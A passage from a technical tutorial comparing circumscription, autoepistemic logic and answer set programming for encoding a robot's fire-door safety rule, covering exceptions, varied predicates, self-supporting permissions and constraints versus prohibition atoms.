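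McCarthy had the same problem with an example about birds and proposed prioritised circumscription. The writer drops the cancellation axiom and ranks the abnormality predicates, here with ab2 above ab1. We compare models on ab2 first, and on ab1 only if they agree on ab2. During an evacuation, the model with ab2 false is preferred, so the robot may open the door. If there is smoke, ab2 is true in every model, and minimising ab1 then restores the prohibition. The same happens during a drill once the writer adds drill → ab2, provided that *drill* may vary too.

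| What the robot knows | No precedence | Cancellation axiom | ab2 ranked above ab1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| door, evacuation | undecided | allowed | allowed |
| door, evacuation, smoke | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| door, evacuation, drill (after adding only drill → ab2) | forbidden | undecided | forbidden |

Brewka and colleagues give a theorem of Vladimir Lifschitz that reduces ranking to a conjunction of ordinary circumscriptions. For the fire door, one circumscription minimises ab2 while ab1 and the other varied predicates can change, and a second minimises ab1 while ab2 stays fixed.

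The writer still has to supply the ranking. If the drill rule also has exceptions, as in drill ∧ ¬ab3 → ab2, ab3 must rank above ab2. McCarthy wanted a program to deduce such rankings from sentences in its knowledge base, but had not worked out how.

### Which predicates may vary

The verdicts above depend on letting *evacuation* and *smoke* vary. If the policy instead holds *evacuation* fixed and the robot knows only *door*, we can compare models without an evacuation only with each other. The best of these has no abnormality and contains *forbidden*. In the best model with an evacuation, ab1 is true and the robot may open the door. Neither model rules out the other because they differ on a fixed predicate, so the robot gets no verdict.

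If *evacuation* varies, we can compare the two models. The one without an evacuation has less abnormality, so it is the only minimal model, and both *forbidden* and ¬*evacuation* follow. The robot concludes that nobody is evacuating the building merely because an evacuation would make one of its rules abnormal. In default logic, the prohibition with ¬*evacuation* in its justification also gave *forbidden*, but without concluding ¬*evacuation*.

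The writer must also choose whether to fix *smoke* or let it vary. If *smoke* is fixed, the robot cannot conclude whether it may open the door in an evacuation with no smoke report. If *smoke* varies, the robot concludes that it may open the door and that the air behind the door is clear. In default logic, the writer could avoid the second conclusion by writing the smoke rule as a one-way inference rule, but circumscription uses classical implications, which always entail their contrapositives.

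McCarthy lists unwanted factual conclusions among the method's unsolved problems. For example, his bird axioms can imply that there are no ostriches if no one has mentioned any. He also distinguishes several uses of nonmonotonic reasoning, and the fire-door rule combines two of them. "The meeting will be on Wednesday unless another decision is explicitly made" expresses a policy, which people can adopt without judging how likely a change is. The assumption that a tool works is a conjecture, which may be false. "Forbidden unless there is an evacuation" is also a policy, but circumscription implements it through a conjecture about the building.

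One remedy is to replace *evacuation* and *smoke* with predicates for "the robot has a report of an evacuation" and "the robot has a report of smoke". If these vary, the robot concludes only that it has no such reports, which is true and something it can check. The writer must decide separately what the robot should do when a detector is broken.

Letting too many predicates vary has stranger results. During an evacuation, every fire door is an exception to at least one default. If *door* may vary, the robot therefore concludes that the building has no fire doors except those it knows about. McCarthy found that if he let every species in his bird axioms vary and named no individual birds, circumscription implied that there were no birds.

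Minimising a more cautious predicate does not solve the problem. McCarthy considers the rule that it is unsafe to cross railway tracks if a train may be coming. Someone trying to catch a train on the far side should take the bridge, but should not conclude that the train is already there and give up. Circumscription has no direct way to express "may be coming". McCarthy suggests minimising "safe to cross", but doubts that this is completely satisfactory. If the robot at the fire door has the rule "if there is no smoke, it is safe to open", and it minimises *safe* while letting *smoke* vary, it concludes that there is smoke and may report a fire that nobody has seen.

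The policy is therefore part of the specification, like the rules, and a reviewer needs to see both. McCarthy suggested storing it in a separate database available to the program, but noted that the list of varied predicates would need updating with every new kind of thing. If the writer adds drill → ab2 but forgets to let *drill* vary, the robot no longer gets a verdict in an ordinary evacuation unless someone tells it that this is not a drill. Lifschitz, in *Circumscriptive Theories*, proposed stating the policy in axioms alongside the other knowledge, so that the robot can reason about it too.

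### When the formula reduces to first-order logic

Some circumscriptions are equivalent to a first-order sentence, which ordinary theorem provers can handle. Lifschitz proved several results of this kind in 1985, and Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1997), in *Computing Circumscription Revisited*, restate them. In the simplest case, the theory has the form

B(P) ∧ (U ≤ P)

where U ≤ P means that every U is a P, U does not mention P, and B(P) contains P only under negation. Minimising P, with everything else fixed, then gives B(U) ∧ (P = U). The rules force only the U's to be P's, so minimisation makes them the only ones.

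The fire-door rules with the cancellation axiom fit this pattern if we hold *door*, *evacuation* and *smoke* fixed and let only *forbidden* vary. The first step is to remove *forbidden*. Another of Lifschitz's results lets us replace the rules, inside the minimisation, by the condition that some verdict satisfies them all. A verdict exists as long as no active rules clash. The permission clashes with the smoke rule when there is smoke during an evacuation, unless ab2 is true. What remains is

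door ∧ evacuation → ab1
door ∧ evacuation ∧ smoke → ab2

Minimising ab1 and ab2 turns each "if" into "if and only if":

ab1 ↔ door ∧ evacuation
ab2 ↔ door ∧ evacuation ∧ smoke

Substituting these definitions into the two defaults gives

door ∧ ¬evacuation → forbidden
door ∧ evacuation ∧ ¬smoke → ¬forbidden

The first of these sentences is the repaired conditional that failed in classical logic because someone had to supply ¬evacuation. For the same reason, *door* alone yields no verdict when the circumstances are held fixed. Under that policy, circumscription only compiles the defaults into classical rules that list all their written exceptions. That can still be useful, because the writer can add an exception to the original rules and recompile them instead of editing the list by hand.

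Reduction always succeeds when every predicate takes at most one argument and there are no function symbols, as with rules about the properties of individual doors. For other theories, Doherty and colleagues developed an algorithm that either returns an equivalent first-order formula or reports failure, though an equivalent formula may still exist when it fails. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988) instead translated some circumscriptive theories into logic programs, for which they also defined stable models.

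### Strengths and limits

Circumscription is safer than default logic for a program that saves its conclusions because propositional circumscription is cautiously monotonic, as Brewka and colleagues explain. In default logic, saving the door's maintenance flag as a fact removed the prohibition on opening it. Circumscription avoids this by drawing fewer conclusions from the start. Written with ab predicates, the example has a second minimal model in which the prohibition is abnormal, the robot may open the door, and there is no flag. The program therefore cannot conclude that the door is flagged, so it does not save the flag as a fact.

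A consistent set of propositional rules also always has a minimal model. The ring of three doors, each shut unless the next one is, had no extension in default logic. If each rule has an abnormality predicate, circumscription implies that at least two doors are shut, but not which ones. The rest of the rule book still works, but the writer gets no warning that these rules are circular.

Circumscription can also draw conclusions about objects that have no names. McCarthy compares it with a default that no block is on another unless someone has said so. The default lets us conclude that each named block is not on block A, while circumscription lets us conclude that nothing is on A. A robot could likewise conclude that nobody is standing behind a door, even without a list of the people in the building. Someone writing a safety rule may prefer to hold the predicate for standing behind the door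 fixed, so that only a sensor or a person can settle whether anyone is there.

A report of the form "one or the other" causes a contradiction under Reiter's closed-world assumption, but not under circumscription. Suppose that during an evacuation the robot learns that there is smoke behind door 1 or door 2. Circumscription with *smoke* varied leaves two minimal models, one for each door, so the robot does not get permission to open either. However, it also concludes that only one door has smoke behind it, which the report did not establish.

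No proof procedure can find every conclusion of every circumscription in full first-order logic. Perlis and Minker, in *Completeness Results for Circumscription*, explain this with an example from Martin Davis. If we take the usual axioms of arithmetic and minimise "is a natural number", the minimal models contain only the ordinary natural numbers, and no computable set of axioms can prove everything true of those. They also prove that this problem does not arise when there is a known limit on how many things the minimised and varied predicates can apply to, as in a building with a fixed number of doors. A program can always decide what follows from circumscribed propositional rules, although this is probably harder than classical reasoning.

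Some consistent first-order theories have no minimal model. For example, a theory might say that a sensor becomes abnormal on some day and stays abnormal on every later day, in a calendar with no end. Moving the first fault to the next day always makes the set of abnormal days smaller, so no model is minimal. The circumscription is then contradictory and implies both that the robot may open the door and that it must not. *On the Computability of Circumscription* proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of first-order sentences has a minimal model. A writer can avoid the problem by using only sentences about all objects, without "there is", and by not letting function symbols vary. Every consistent theory of this form has a minimal model, and the fire-door rules are of this form.

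## Writing the rule in autoepistemic logic

Under circumscription, a robot that knows only that it is at a fire door may conclude that nobody is evacuating the building. Autoepistemic logic lets the rule writer avoid this by stating exceptions in terms of what the robot believes. It adds the symbol L, read "it is believed that", to classical logic. The sentence ¬L evacuation means the robot does not believe there is an evacuation, whereas L ¬evacuation means it believes there is none.

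Moore (1985), in *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic*, reworked earlier logics by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle into a model of how an ideally rational agent reasons about its own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his example of someone who would know about an older brother if he had one, does not believe that he has one, and concludes that he has none:

¬L brother → ¬brother

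This person relies on knowing all about his own siblings, not on any estimate of how common older brothers are. He may know nothing about anyone else's siblings. A rule writer can likewise treat the robot's information as complete on one subject, such as evacuation alarms, but not on another, such as smoke.

### Expansions

Let T be the rules and facts, and let E be a candidate set of beliefs. E should contain every classical consequence of its members, Lp for every sentence p it contains, and ¬Lp for every sentence p it does not. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed these conditions, which describe an agent that reasons perfectly and knows what it does and does not believe. They still allow beliefs that T does not support. For example, a set containing *brother* can satisfy them even if T consists only of the rule above.

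Moore therefore required every belief to follow from T and the agent's correct reports of what it does and does not believe. E is an expansion of T (Moore's full term is "stable expansion") if

E = Cn(T ∪ {Lp : p ∈ E} ∪ {¬Lp : p ∉ E})

Here Cn(X) is the set of classical consequences of X, with each sentence of the form Lp treated as a basic proposition. This excludes the set containing *brother*, because *brother* does not follow from the rule even if we add L brother.

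E appears on both sides of the equation, so we again have to guess and check. Brewka and colleagues describe a method that guesses only about the L-sentences that occur in T. For each such sentence Lp, we assume either Lp or ¬Lp, add the assumptions to T, and derive the consequences. The guess succeeds if p follows in exactly the cases where we assumed Lp, and each successful guess determines one expansion.

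### The fire door

The general prohibition becomes

door ∧ ¬L evacuation → forbidden

If *door* is the only fact, there are two guesses to check:

| Assumption | Does *evacuation* follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ¬L evacuation | No, as assumed | An expansion, which contains *forbidden* |
| L evacuation | No, contrary to the assumption | No expansion |

The single expansion contains *forbidden* but leaves open whether there is an evacuation. The complete encoding is

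- Prohibition: door ∧ ¬L evacuation → forbidden
- Permission: door ∧ evacuation ∧ ¬L forbidden → ¬forbidden
- Smoke rule: door ∧ L smoke → forbidden

These rules pass the basic test, and each of the three sets of facts has one expansion. Given *door* and *evacuation*, the prohibition no longer applies, nothing else yields *forbidden*, and the permission takes effect. If *smoke* is also a fact, the smoke rule yields *forbidden*, which blocks the permission.

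In both default logic and circumscription, the robot inferred from permission that there was no smoke. The L in the smoke rule prevents this unwanted inference. The robot infers only that it does not believe there is smoke, which is true. Handling the drill takes one more line, door ∧ L drill → forbidden, though this makes the drill rule strict.

The encoding fails when permission comes from a source the writer did not foresee. Suppose a fire officer allows the robot to open the door when there is no evacuation, and someone records this as the fact ¬forbidden. Together with *door* and the prohibition, this implies L evacuation, but nothing implies *evacuation*. Neither guess about whether *evacuation* is believed succeeds, so the theory has no expansion. Adding ¬L ¬forbidden to the prohibition's conditions fixes this, because the prohibition then no longer applies when permission is established.

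### A permission that supports itself

Suppose a writer wants the robot to trust its own record of permissions and adds

L permitted → permitted

Without the L, this rule would be a tautology and would change nothing. With it, both guesses succeed. If we assume ¬L permitted, we cannot derive *permitted*, so the assumption holds. If we assume L permitted, we can use the rule to derive *permitted*, which confirms the assumption. In this second expansion, the robot has permission only because it believes it does.

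Now suppose that permission is what lifts the prohibition:

door ∧ ¬L permitted → forbidden

At an ordinary fire door, one expansion contains *forbidden* and the other contains *permitted*, so a credulous robot may open the door although nobody has given it permission. Skeptical reasoning does not yield *permitted*, but it no longer yields *forbidden* either, so a robot that may do anything not proved forbidden will still open the door.

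The loop can run through several rules, as when authority is delegated in a circle. One rule might have the robot log every permission it believes it has, while another treats every logged permission as valid. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, 2011) gives a case where such a loop is reasonable: a patient who believes she is getting better becomes optimistic, and optimism makes her better. The robot's case is different because its belief that it has permission does not cause anyone to grant it.

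The second expansion is not grounded in the sense that Reiter's definition of an extension guarantees. Moore also called his expansions "grounded", but in a weaker sense, because his definition lets a reasoner use L *permitted* as a premise when deriving *permitted*.

We could keep only the minimal expansions, where an expansion is minimal if no other expansion's L-free sentences are a proper subset of its own. This removes the unwanted expansion for the rule L permitted → permitted alone. It fails once we add the prohibition, because one expansion contains *forbidden* but not *permitted*, and the other contains *permitted* but not *forbidden*. Neither set of L-free sentences includes the other, so both expansions are minimal.

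Kurt Konolige proposed stricter forms of groundedness in 1988. His "strongly grounded" expansions exclude the self-supporting permission, but Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński point out in *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* that these expansions depend on how the theory is written. Replacing a rule with a logically equivalent one may therefore change the verdicts.

### Translating defaults

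Konolige also proposed a translation from default logic. The default α : β / γ becomes

Lα ∧ ¬L¬β → γ

or "if α is believed and β is not believed to be false, then γ". The normal default for the prohibition, door : forbidden / forbidden, becomes L door ∧ ¬L ¬forbidden → forbidden.

The translation can add sets of conclusions that default logic excludes. Take the default permitted : ¬smoke / permitted, which someone might write to mean that a permission stands unless there is smoke. In Reiter's logic this default does nothing, because the robot must derive *permitted* before it can apply the default. With no facts, the only extension does not contain *permitted*. The translation is L permitted ∧ ¬L smoke → permitted, which has a second expansion where *permitted* supports itself.

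Brewka and colleagues report that every extension of a default theory still corresponds to an expansion of its translation. The match is exact if no default has a prerequisite, since the translation then contains no condition of the form Lα that could support itself. In 1995 Georg Gottlob found a translation that works for all default theories, but how it translates each default depends on the rest of the theory. He also proved that no translation that handles defaults one by one can match Reiter's extensions with Moore's expansions for all default theories. A writer using Gottlob's translation might have to retranslate the old rules after adding a new one.

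Denecker and colleagues found that the mismatch comes from how the two logics test a guess, not from Konolige's translation. Moore's test checks all conditions against the guess. Reiter's test checks only negative conditions, such as ¬L smoke, against the guess, and checks positive conditions, such as L permitted, against what the reasoner has derived so far from the facts. Under Reiter's test, a reasoner never derives *permitted* from the rule L permitted → permitted, because the rule can't apply until *permitted* has been derived.

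Either test can be used in either logic. Denecker and colleagues also defined two methods that involve no guessing and always produce a single result, though it may leave some beliefs undecided. Under Konolige's translation, the two logics agree exactly for each of the four methods:

| Method | In default logic | In autoepistemic logic | Result for L permitted → permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all conditions against the guess | Weak extensions | Moore's expansions | Two sets, one with *permitted* |
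| Derive positive conditions from the facts | Reiter's extensions | Stable extensions | One set, without *permitted* |
| Settle only what follows without any assumption | Kripke-Kleene semantics | Kripke-Kleene semantics | Undecided |
| Also assume ignorance where this is consistent | Well-founded semantics | Well-founded semantics | *permitted* is not believed |

For safety rules, Moore's method is therefore the riskiest of the four. A writer can keep the L notation and use stable extensions instead, which exclude self-supporting permissions. When rules conflict, the well-founded method cautiously leaves the conflict undecided, and its result is probably easier to compute than the conclusions shared by all stable extensions. If it leaves nothing undecided, the theory has exactly one stable extension. Denecker and colleagues recommend writing rules that meet this condition, but they accept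 several extensions when the writer has deliberately left a conflict open.

### Rules about what the robot knows

Denecker and colleagues also argue that "most A's are B's" is a different kind of statement from "if something is an A and is not known not to be a B, it is a B". A single unknown exception makes the second statement false, even though the first can still be true. They conclude that both Moore's logic and Reiter's are about what a theory does and does not establish, rather than what is usually the case.

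This is a drawback for reasoning about birds, but it suits many safety rules. A building's managers can decide that opening a fire door is forbidden unless the robot has established that there is an evacuation. The rule is then a policy, like McCarthy's rule about Wednesday meetings, and an unreported evacuation can't make it false.

The L operator also lets a writer state which side bears the burden of proof. Compare the smoke rule with "forbidden unless it is known that the area is clear":

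- door ∧ L smoke → forbidden
- door ∧ ¬L clear → forbidden

| Smoke detector | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports smoke | forbidden | forbidden |
| Reports clear air | does not apply | does not apply |
| Broken, no report | does not apply | forbidden |

The second rule protects against a broken detector, but it changes one of the wanted verdicts. During an evacuation with no report about the air, the door now stays shut, even if people are trapped behind it. The writer can instead keep the first rule and add one that makes the robot ask for help:

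door ∧ ¬L smoke ∧ ¬L ¬smoke → callOperator

Expressing this in default logic required two contradictory justifications, whereas here we can write directly that the robot does not know either way. However, L applies to whatever follows from the recorded facts and rules, even if it is false. If a faulty detector reports clear air and the system records this as a fact, the robot "knows" that the air is clear, and none of these rules will stop it from opening the door.

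### Descendants

Few people write rules directly in autoepistemic logic. Self-support is one problem, and variables are another. When a quantifier outside L binds a variable inside it, as in "for every door, if the robot does not believe that this door is clear ...", reasoning becomes highly undecidable. Brewka and colleagues therefore cover only the propositional case, where the writer must state a separate rule for each door. Even then, deciding whether an expansion exists is as hard as deciding whether a propositional default theory has an extension, and probably harder than classical reasoning.

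The idea has survived mainly in answer set programming. In *About negation-as-failure and the informal semantics of Logic Programming*, Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) explain that an answer set program can be read as a list headed "All the agent knows is". Gelfond and Lifschitz translated "c if a and not b" as a ∧ ¬L b → c. Only the negated condition gets an L, so "permitted if permitted" becomes a harmless tautology.

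Answer set programs can still have trouble expressing that something is unknown. *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information* (Gelfond, 1994) shows this with a college that interviews students when it cannot determine whether they are eligible for a scholarship. Mike's grades are either fair or high. High grades would make him eligible, but fair grades alone would leave his eligibility undetermined. The program has one answer set for each possibility, and a rule using "not" calls for an interview only in the answer set with fair grades. Skeptical reasoning accepts only what holds in every answer set, so the college cannot conclude that it should interview Mike, although it does not know whether he is eligible.

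Gelfond's solution, now called epistemic logic programs, adds two operators that refer to all the answer sets. K p means that p is true in every answer set, and M p means that p is true in at least one. If the interview rule has the condition "neither K eligible nor K ¬eligible", both answer sets include the interview. A robot could use the same kind of rule to call a human operator when it has established only that there is smoke behind door 1 or door 2.

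To evaluate such a program, we guess a collection of answer sets and use it to decide which K and M conditions are true. We delete the rules whose conditions fail and remove the true conditions from the rules that remain. If the resulting program has exactly the guessed answer sets, the collection is a "world view" of the original. Under this definition, the rule "permitted if K permitted" has two world views, and in one of them the permission is again justified only by itself. Gelfond and others later proposed definitions that exclude this case, but these give different results from one another for some other programs.

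## Writing the rule as an answer set program

Answer set programming also lets a reasoner draw conclusions from what it does not believe. The rule writer types the rules into a file, and a program called a solver computes the conclusions.

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz defined the meaning of such programs in terms of "stable models", to explain how negation works in the programming language Prolog. In 1991 they added a second kind of negation and allowed "or" in conclusions. Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2011) recount that Gelfond and Lifschitz also introduced the term "answer set" that year, and that others first described answer set programming as a way of solving problems in 1999.

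The order of the rules does not matter in an answer set program, unlike in Prolog. *Answer Set Programming*, by Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, gives a Prolog program for reversing a list that can run forever if someone swaps two conditions in one rule. In an answer set program, a fire officer and a ventilation engineer can each add rules anywhere in the file, and the position of those rules does not affect the conclusions.

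### Facts, rules and two kinds of negation

A fact is a statement followed by a full stop, such as `door(d1).` for "the robot is at fire door 1". A rule has the form

```
c :- a1, ..., am, not b1, ..., not bn.
```

It means: conclude c if every a is established and no b is. The part before `:-` is the head and the part after it is the body. Names that begin with a capital letter are variables, so a rule about `D` covers every door. The fire-door rules become

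```
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), not evacuation.
-forbidden(D) :- door(D), evacuation, not smoke(D).
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), smoke(D).
```

The word `not` is default negation: `not smoke(D)` holds if the program cannot derive `smoke(D)`. The minus sign is strong negation: `-smoke(D)` holds only if a fact or rule establishes that there is no smoke. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, list the shades of certainty that the two negations can express together:

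| Condition in a rule | When it holds |
|---|---|
| `smoke(D)` | Smoke is established |
| `not -smoke(D)` | Nothing establishes that the air is clear, so there may be smoke |
| `not smoke(D), not -smoke(D)` | Neither is established |
| `not smoke(D)` | Nothing establishes smoke, so the air may be clear |
| `-smoke(D)` | Clear air is established |

The third row gives the rule for calling an operator without any special device:

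```
callOperator(D) :- door(D), evacuation, not smoke(D), not -smoke(D).
```

The second fire-door rule uses `not smoke(D)`, so a missing smoke report satisfies that condition for opening the door. If the rule used `-smoke(D)` instead, it would require a report of clear air. A driver at a railway crossing has the same choice between crossing when no train has been reported and crossing only when the track is known to be clear.

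### How to find an answer set

A literal is a basic statement, such as `smoke(d1)`, or its strong negation. An answer set is a set of literals that the program supports, and it may not contain both a statement and its strong negation. As in default logic, the definition works by guessing and checking:

1. Replace every rule that contains variables with all its instances, one for each door. This step is called grounding.
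2. Guess a set of literals S.
3. Delete every rule that contains `not b` for some b in S.
4. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The result is called the reduct.
5. Start from the facts and apply the rules of the reduct until nothing new follows. If this produces exactly S, then S is an answer set.

The fifth step starts from the facts alone, so its conclusions are grounded. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) illustrates this with the rule "p if p". A guess that contains p fails because, with no facts, the reduct yields nothing.

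### The fire door by hand

Let `door(d1)` be the only fact, and guess the set containing `door(d1)` and `forbidden(d1)`. Neither `evacuation` nor `smoke(d1)` is in the guess, so we keep all three rules and delete their `not` conditions:

```
forbidden(d1)  :- door(d1).
-forbidden(d1) :- door(d1), evacuation.
forbidden(d1)  :- door(d1), smoke(d1).
```

The first rule derives `forbidden(d1)` from `door(d1)`, and the other two rules do not apply. The derived set matches the guess, so it is an answer set.

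Could the robot imagine an evacuation and so escape the prohibition? If we add `evacuation` to the guess, the first rule disappears, but nothing in the reduct yields `evacuation`, so the guess fails. This holds in general. Ferraris, Lee and Lifschitz, in *Stable Models and Circumscription*, prove that a predicate which occurs only in conditions is false throughout every answer set. An evacuation or smoke can therefore enter an answer set only as a reported fact. Since these are the only two statements that follow `not` in the program, the reported facts determine the reduct, and each case has exactly one answer set:

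| Facts | Rules left in the reduct | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `door(d1)` | All three | `forbidden(d1)` |
| `door(d1)`, `evacuation` | The permission and the smoke rule | `-forbidden(d1)` |
| `door(d1)`, `evacuation`, `smoke(d1)` | The smoke rule | `forbidden(d1)` |

The program passes the basic test. It also avoids concluding that there is no evacuation or no smoke, as the robot did under circumscription. Rules run only from body to head, so the program can't use the smoke rule to infer from `-forbidden(d1)` that there is no smoke.

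A reviewer should therefore not read an answer set as a description of the building. Denecker and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a man who loses contact with his family after an earthquake, and the program `unhappy :- not safe.` Its answer set contains only `unhappy`. If the program describes what the man knows, he has no news and is unhappy, but his family may be safe. Some programmers instead read the rules for each predicate as its complete definition. A predicate with no rules is then false, so the same program means that the family is not safe. Both readings fit the mathematics equally well, so two people can run the same program, get the same output and disagree about what it means.

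### Adding the drill in one line

Now suppose that a drill should not lift the prohibition. Adding only

```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), drill.
```

leads to a contradiction in an evacuation drill, because the old permission rule still derives `-forbidden(d1)`. The program then has no answer set, and the writer has to go back and add `not drill` to the permission rule as well.

A version with abnormality predicates avoids this editing:

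```
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), not ab1(D).
-forbidden(D) :- door(D), evacuation, not ab2(D).
ab1(D)        :- door(D), evacuation, not ab2(D).
forbidden(D)  :- door(D), smoke(D).
ab2(D)        :- door(D), smoke(D).
```

As before, `ab1` switches off the general prohibition and `ab2` switches off the evacuation permission. The third rule switches off the prohibition only while the permission is in force. The drill now takes one added line, and no old rule changes:

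```
ab2(D) :- door(D), drill.
```

We can work out the verdicts in order: first `ab2`, which depends only on facts, then `ab1`, and then `forbidden`.

| Facts | Abnormality derived | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `door(d1)` | None | `forbidden(d1)` |
| `door(d1)`, `evacuation` | `ab1(d1)` | `-forbidden(d1)` |
| `door(d1)`, `evacuation`, `smoke(d1)` | `ab2(d1)` | `forbidden(d1)` |
| `door(d1)`, `evacuation`, `drill`, without the new line | `ab1(d1)` | `-forbidden(d1)` |
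| `door(d1)`, `evacuation`, `drill`, with the new line | `ab2(d1)` | `forbidden(d1)` |

The third rule of this program has the same content as a formula that failed in circumscription, but the rule applies only from body to head. Because `ab2` has no support, the program derives `ab1`, so the writer doesn't need to rank the abnormalities.

The smoke rule appears twice, in the fourth and fifth lines. The fifth line cancels the permission, which would normally restore the default prohibition. But if someone later adds another rule for `ab1`, the prohibition may stay off. The fourth line makes *forbidden* hold regardless of the defaults.

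New permissions take more than one line. Ferraris and colleagues distinguish two kinds of exception. In the weaker kind, the default merely does not apply, so its conclusion is left open. In the stronger kind, the opposite is known to be true. Maintenance could be an exception of the weaker kind:

```
ab1(D) :- door(D), maintenance(D).
```

During maintenance without an evacuation or smoke, the answer set contains neither `forbidden(d1)` nor `-forbidden(d1)`, and the robot needs some policy for acting when it has no verdict. A fire officer's order is an exception of the stronger kind:

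```
-forbidden(D) :- door(D), order(D), not ab3(D).
ab1(D)        :- door(D), order(D), not ab3(D).
ab3(D)        :- door(D), smoke(D).
```

If the writer omits the second line, an order to open an ordinary door makes the program derive both verdicts, so it has no answer set. Ferraris and colleagues show the same failure by deleting one `ab` fact from their example. Omitting the third line also causes this failure when an officer orders the robot to open a door with smoke behind it.

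The writer can prevent the first of these failures by making the prohibition yield to any established permission:

```
forbidden(D) :- door(D), not ab1(D), not -forbidden(D).
```

Whether the guard is wise depends on where the permissions come from. The guarded rule lets a correct order through even if nobody wrote the matching line for `ab1`, but a permission recorded by mistake also overrides it. Without the guard, that mistake would leave the program with no answer set, which somebody would probably notice.

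### Choices, alternatives and constraints

The programs so far have one answer set because the facts settle everything. To plan the robot's actions, the writer also needs a way to leave things open. A choice rule does this with braces:

```
{open(D)} :- door(D).
```

For each door, the solver may include `open(D)` or leave it out, so three doors give eight answer sets. This rule would be a tautology in classical logic ("if there is a door, the robot opens it or does not"), but in answer set programming it gives `open(D)` support that the atom would otherwise lack.

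Choice rules should cover only what the robot decides, never what it is permitted to do. The rule `{permitted}.` is equivalent to `permitted :- not not permitted.`, and Ji points out that a rule of this form has two answer sets, one empty and one in which the conclusion holds. The double negation therefore lets permission support itself, as it can in Moore's autoepistemic logic. The rule `permitted :- permitted.` does not allow this.

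A disjunctive head leaves open which of several things is true:

```
smoke(d1) ; smoke(d2) :- corridorAlarm.
```

For a program with such heads, an answer set is a minimal set that satisfies the reduct. If the corridor alarm sounds and no other rule or fact mentions smoke, there are two answer sets, one with smoke behind each door. As under circumscription, a skeptical reasoner then gets permission for neither door in an evacuation, and the possibility of smoke behind both is left out. Including that possibility requires choice rules for the smoke and a constraint that there is smoke behind at least one door.

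A constraint is a rule with an empty head. It removes every answer set in which its body holds:

```
:- open(D), forbidden(D).
```

Together with the choice rule, this leaves only the plans in which the robot opens no forbidden door. Ferraris and colleagues prove that when a constraint is added to a program, the new answer sets are exactly the old ones that satisfy it. A constraint therefore cannot support any atom. The fact `forbidden(d1).` and the constraint `:- not forbidden(d1).` are equivalent in classical logic, but a program that consists of the fact has one answer set, while a program that consists of the constraint has none, because the constraint requires `forbidden(d1)` to be true and no rule derives it.

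Gupta and colleagues explain a constraint as a rule that undermines itself. The one above behaves like

```
bad :- open(D), forbidden(D), not bad.
```

A guess in which the robot opens a forbidden door cannot be an answer set. If `bad` is not in the guess, the rule derives it, and if `bad` is in the guess, the rule is removed and nothing else supports it. In default logic, a self-defeating rule like this was an accident that left the theory with no extensions. Here the writer uses one deliberately, to exclude only those guesses.

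Weak constraints are for preferences. They put a price on a fault instead of ruling it out:

```
:~ open(D), occupied(D). [3@1, D]
```

Each occupied room whose door the robot opens adds a penalty of 3 at priority level 1. The solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest total penalties, comparing the highest priority level first. The smoke rule should not take this form, because if every plan has a penalty, the plan with the lowest may be one that opens a door onto a fire.

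### A prohibition atom or a constraint

There are two main ways to write that the robot must not open a door. The programs above derive an atom, `forbidden(D)`, and other rules can use it:

```
violation(D)  :- open(D), forbidden(D).
closeAgain(D) :- violation(D).
```

The alternative is the constraint `:- open(D), forbidden(D).`, which leaves no answer set that contains a violation.

For planning, the constraint is the better choice because it removes bad plans before they reach the rest of the system. The atom only labels them, so if the software that carries out the plan does not check for `violation`, the robot opens the door anyway.

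The constraint leaves the program with no answer set once a violation has happened. Suppose the robot opened the door by mistake, or a person propped it open and the log recorded this as the robot's action, so that `open(d1)` is a fact. Every answer set must contain that fact, and the constraint excludes any set that does. The robot then gets no instruction to close the door and no verdicts about any other door. With the atom instead of the constraint, the answer set contains `violation(d1)` and `closeAgain(d1)`. It also contains what is needed to explain that the opening was a violation because it was forbidden, and that it was forbidden because there was smoke.

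Gupta and colleagues make the case for constraints. They start from an old objection to any logic of norms: a description can be true or false, but an obligation is something people follow or break. They conclude that a norm should restrict which situations are acceptable without adding any conclusions. Their translation is

| Norm | Constraint |
|---|---|
| p is obligatory | `:- not p.` |
| p is forbidden | `:- not -p.` |
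| p is permitted | `:- -p.` |

A condition on the norm becomes a further condition in the constraint. The general prohibition at the fire door would be

```
:- door(D), not evacuation, not -open(D).
```

An acceptable answer set must then contain `-open(D)`, which means that the robot does not open the door. The writer declares `open(D)` and `-open(D)` as assumptions the solver may make, so that it can try both.

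They are right that a norm should not create facts about behaviour. In their example, a man called Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. The rule `go :- not -go.` would imply that he went whenever nobody knows whether he did. Likewise, `-open(D) :- door(D), not evacuation.` would make the robot believe that a door is unopened because nobody should have opened it. But this objection does not apply to `forbidden(D)`, which describes what the rule book requires without implying anything about what the robot did.

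Their treatment of permission is harder to accept. In an evacuation without smoke, the permission to open the door becomes

```
:- door(D), evacuation, not smoke(D), -open(D).
```

If the log shows that the robot kept the door shut, this constraint removes the answer set, so an unused permission counts as a fault.

The story of Jones comes from a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to go, and if he goes he ought to tell the neighbours that he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he does not go. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Gupta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by dropping the first obligation once it is established that Jones did not go, which leaves only the duty not to tell.

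For a fire door with the further rule that a robot which opens it must sound an alarm, the same pattern gives

```
open(D) :- door(D), not -open(D), not open(D).
:- open(D), not alarm(D).
```

The first line works as a constraint only until `open(d1)` is a fact. If the solver is allowed to assume `alarm(d1)`, it finds an answer set in which the door is open and the alarm sounds. That set does not record that opening the door was wrong, so an auditor cannot tell a breach from a permitted opening.

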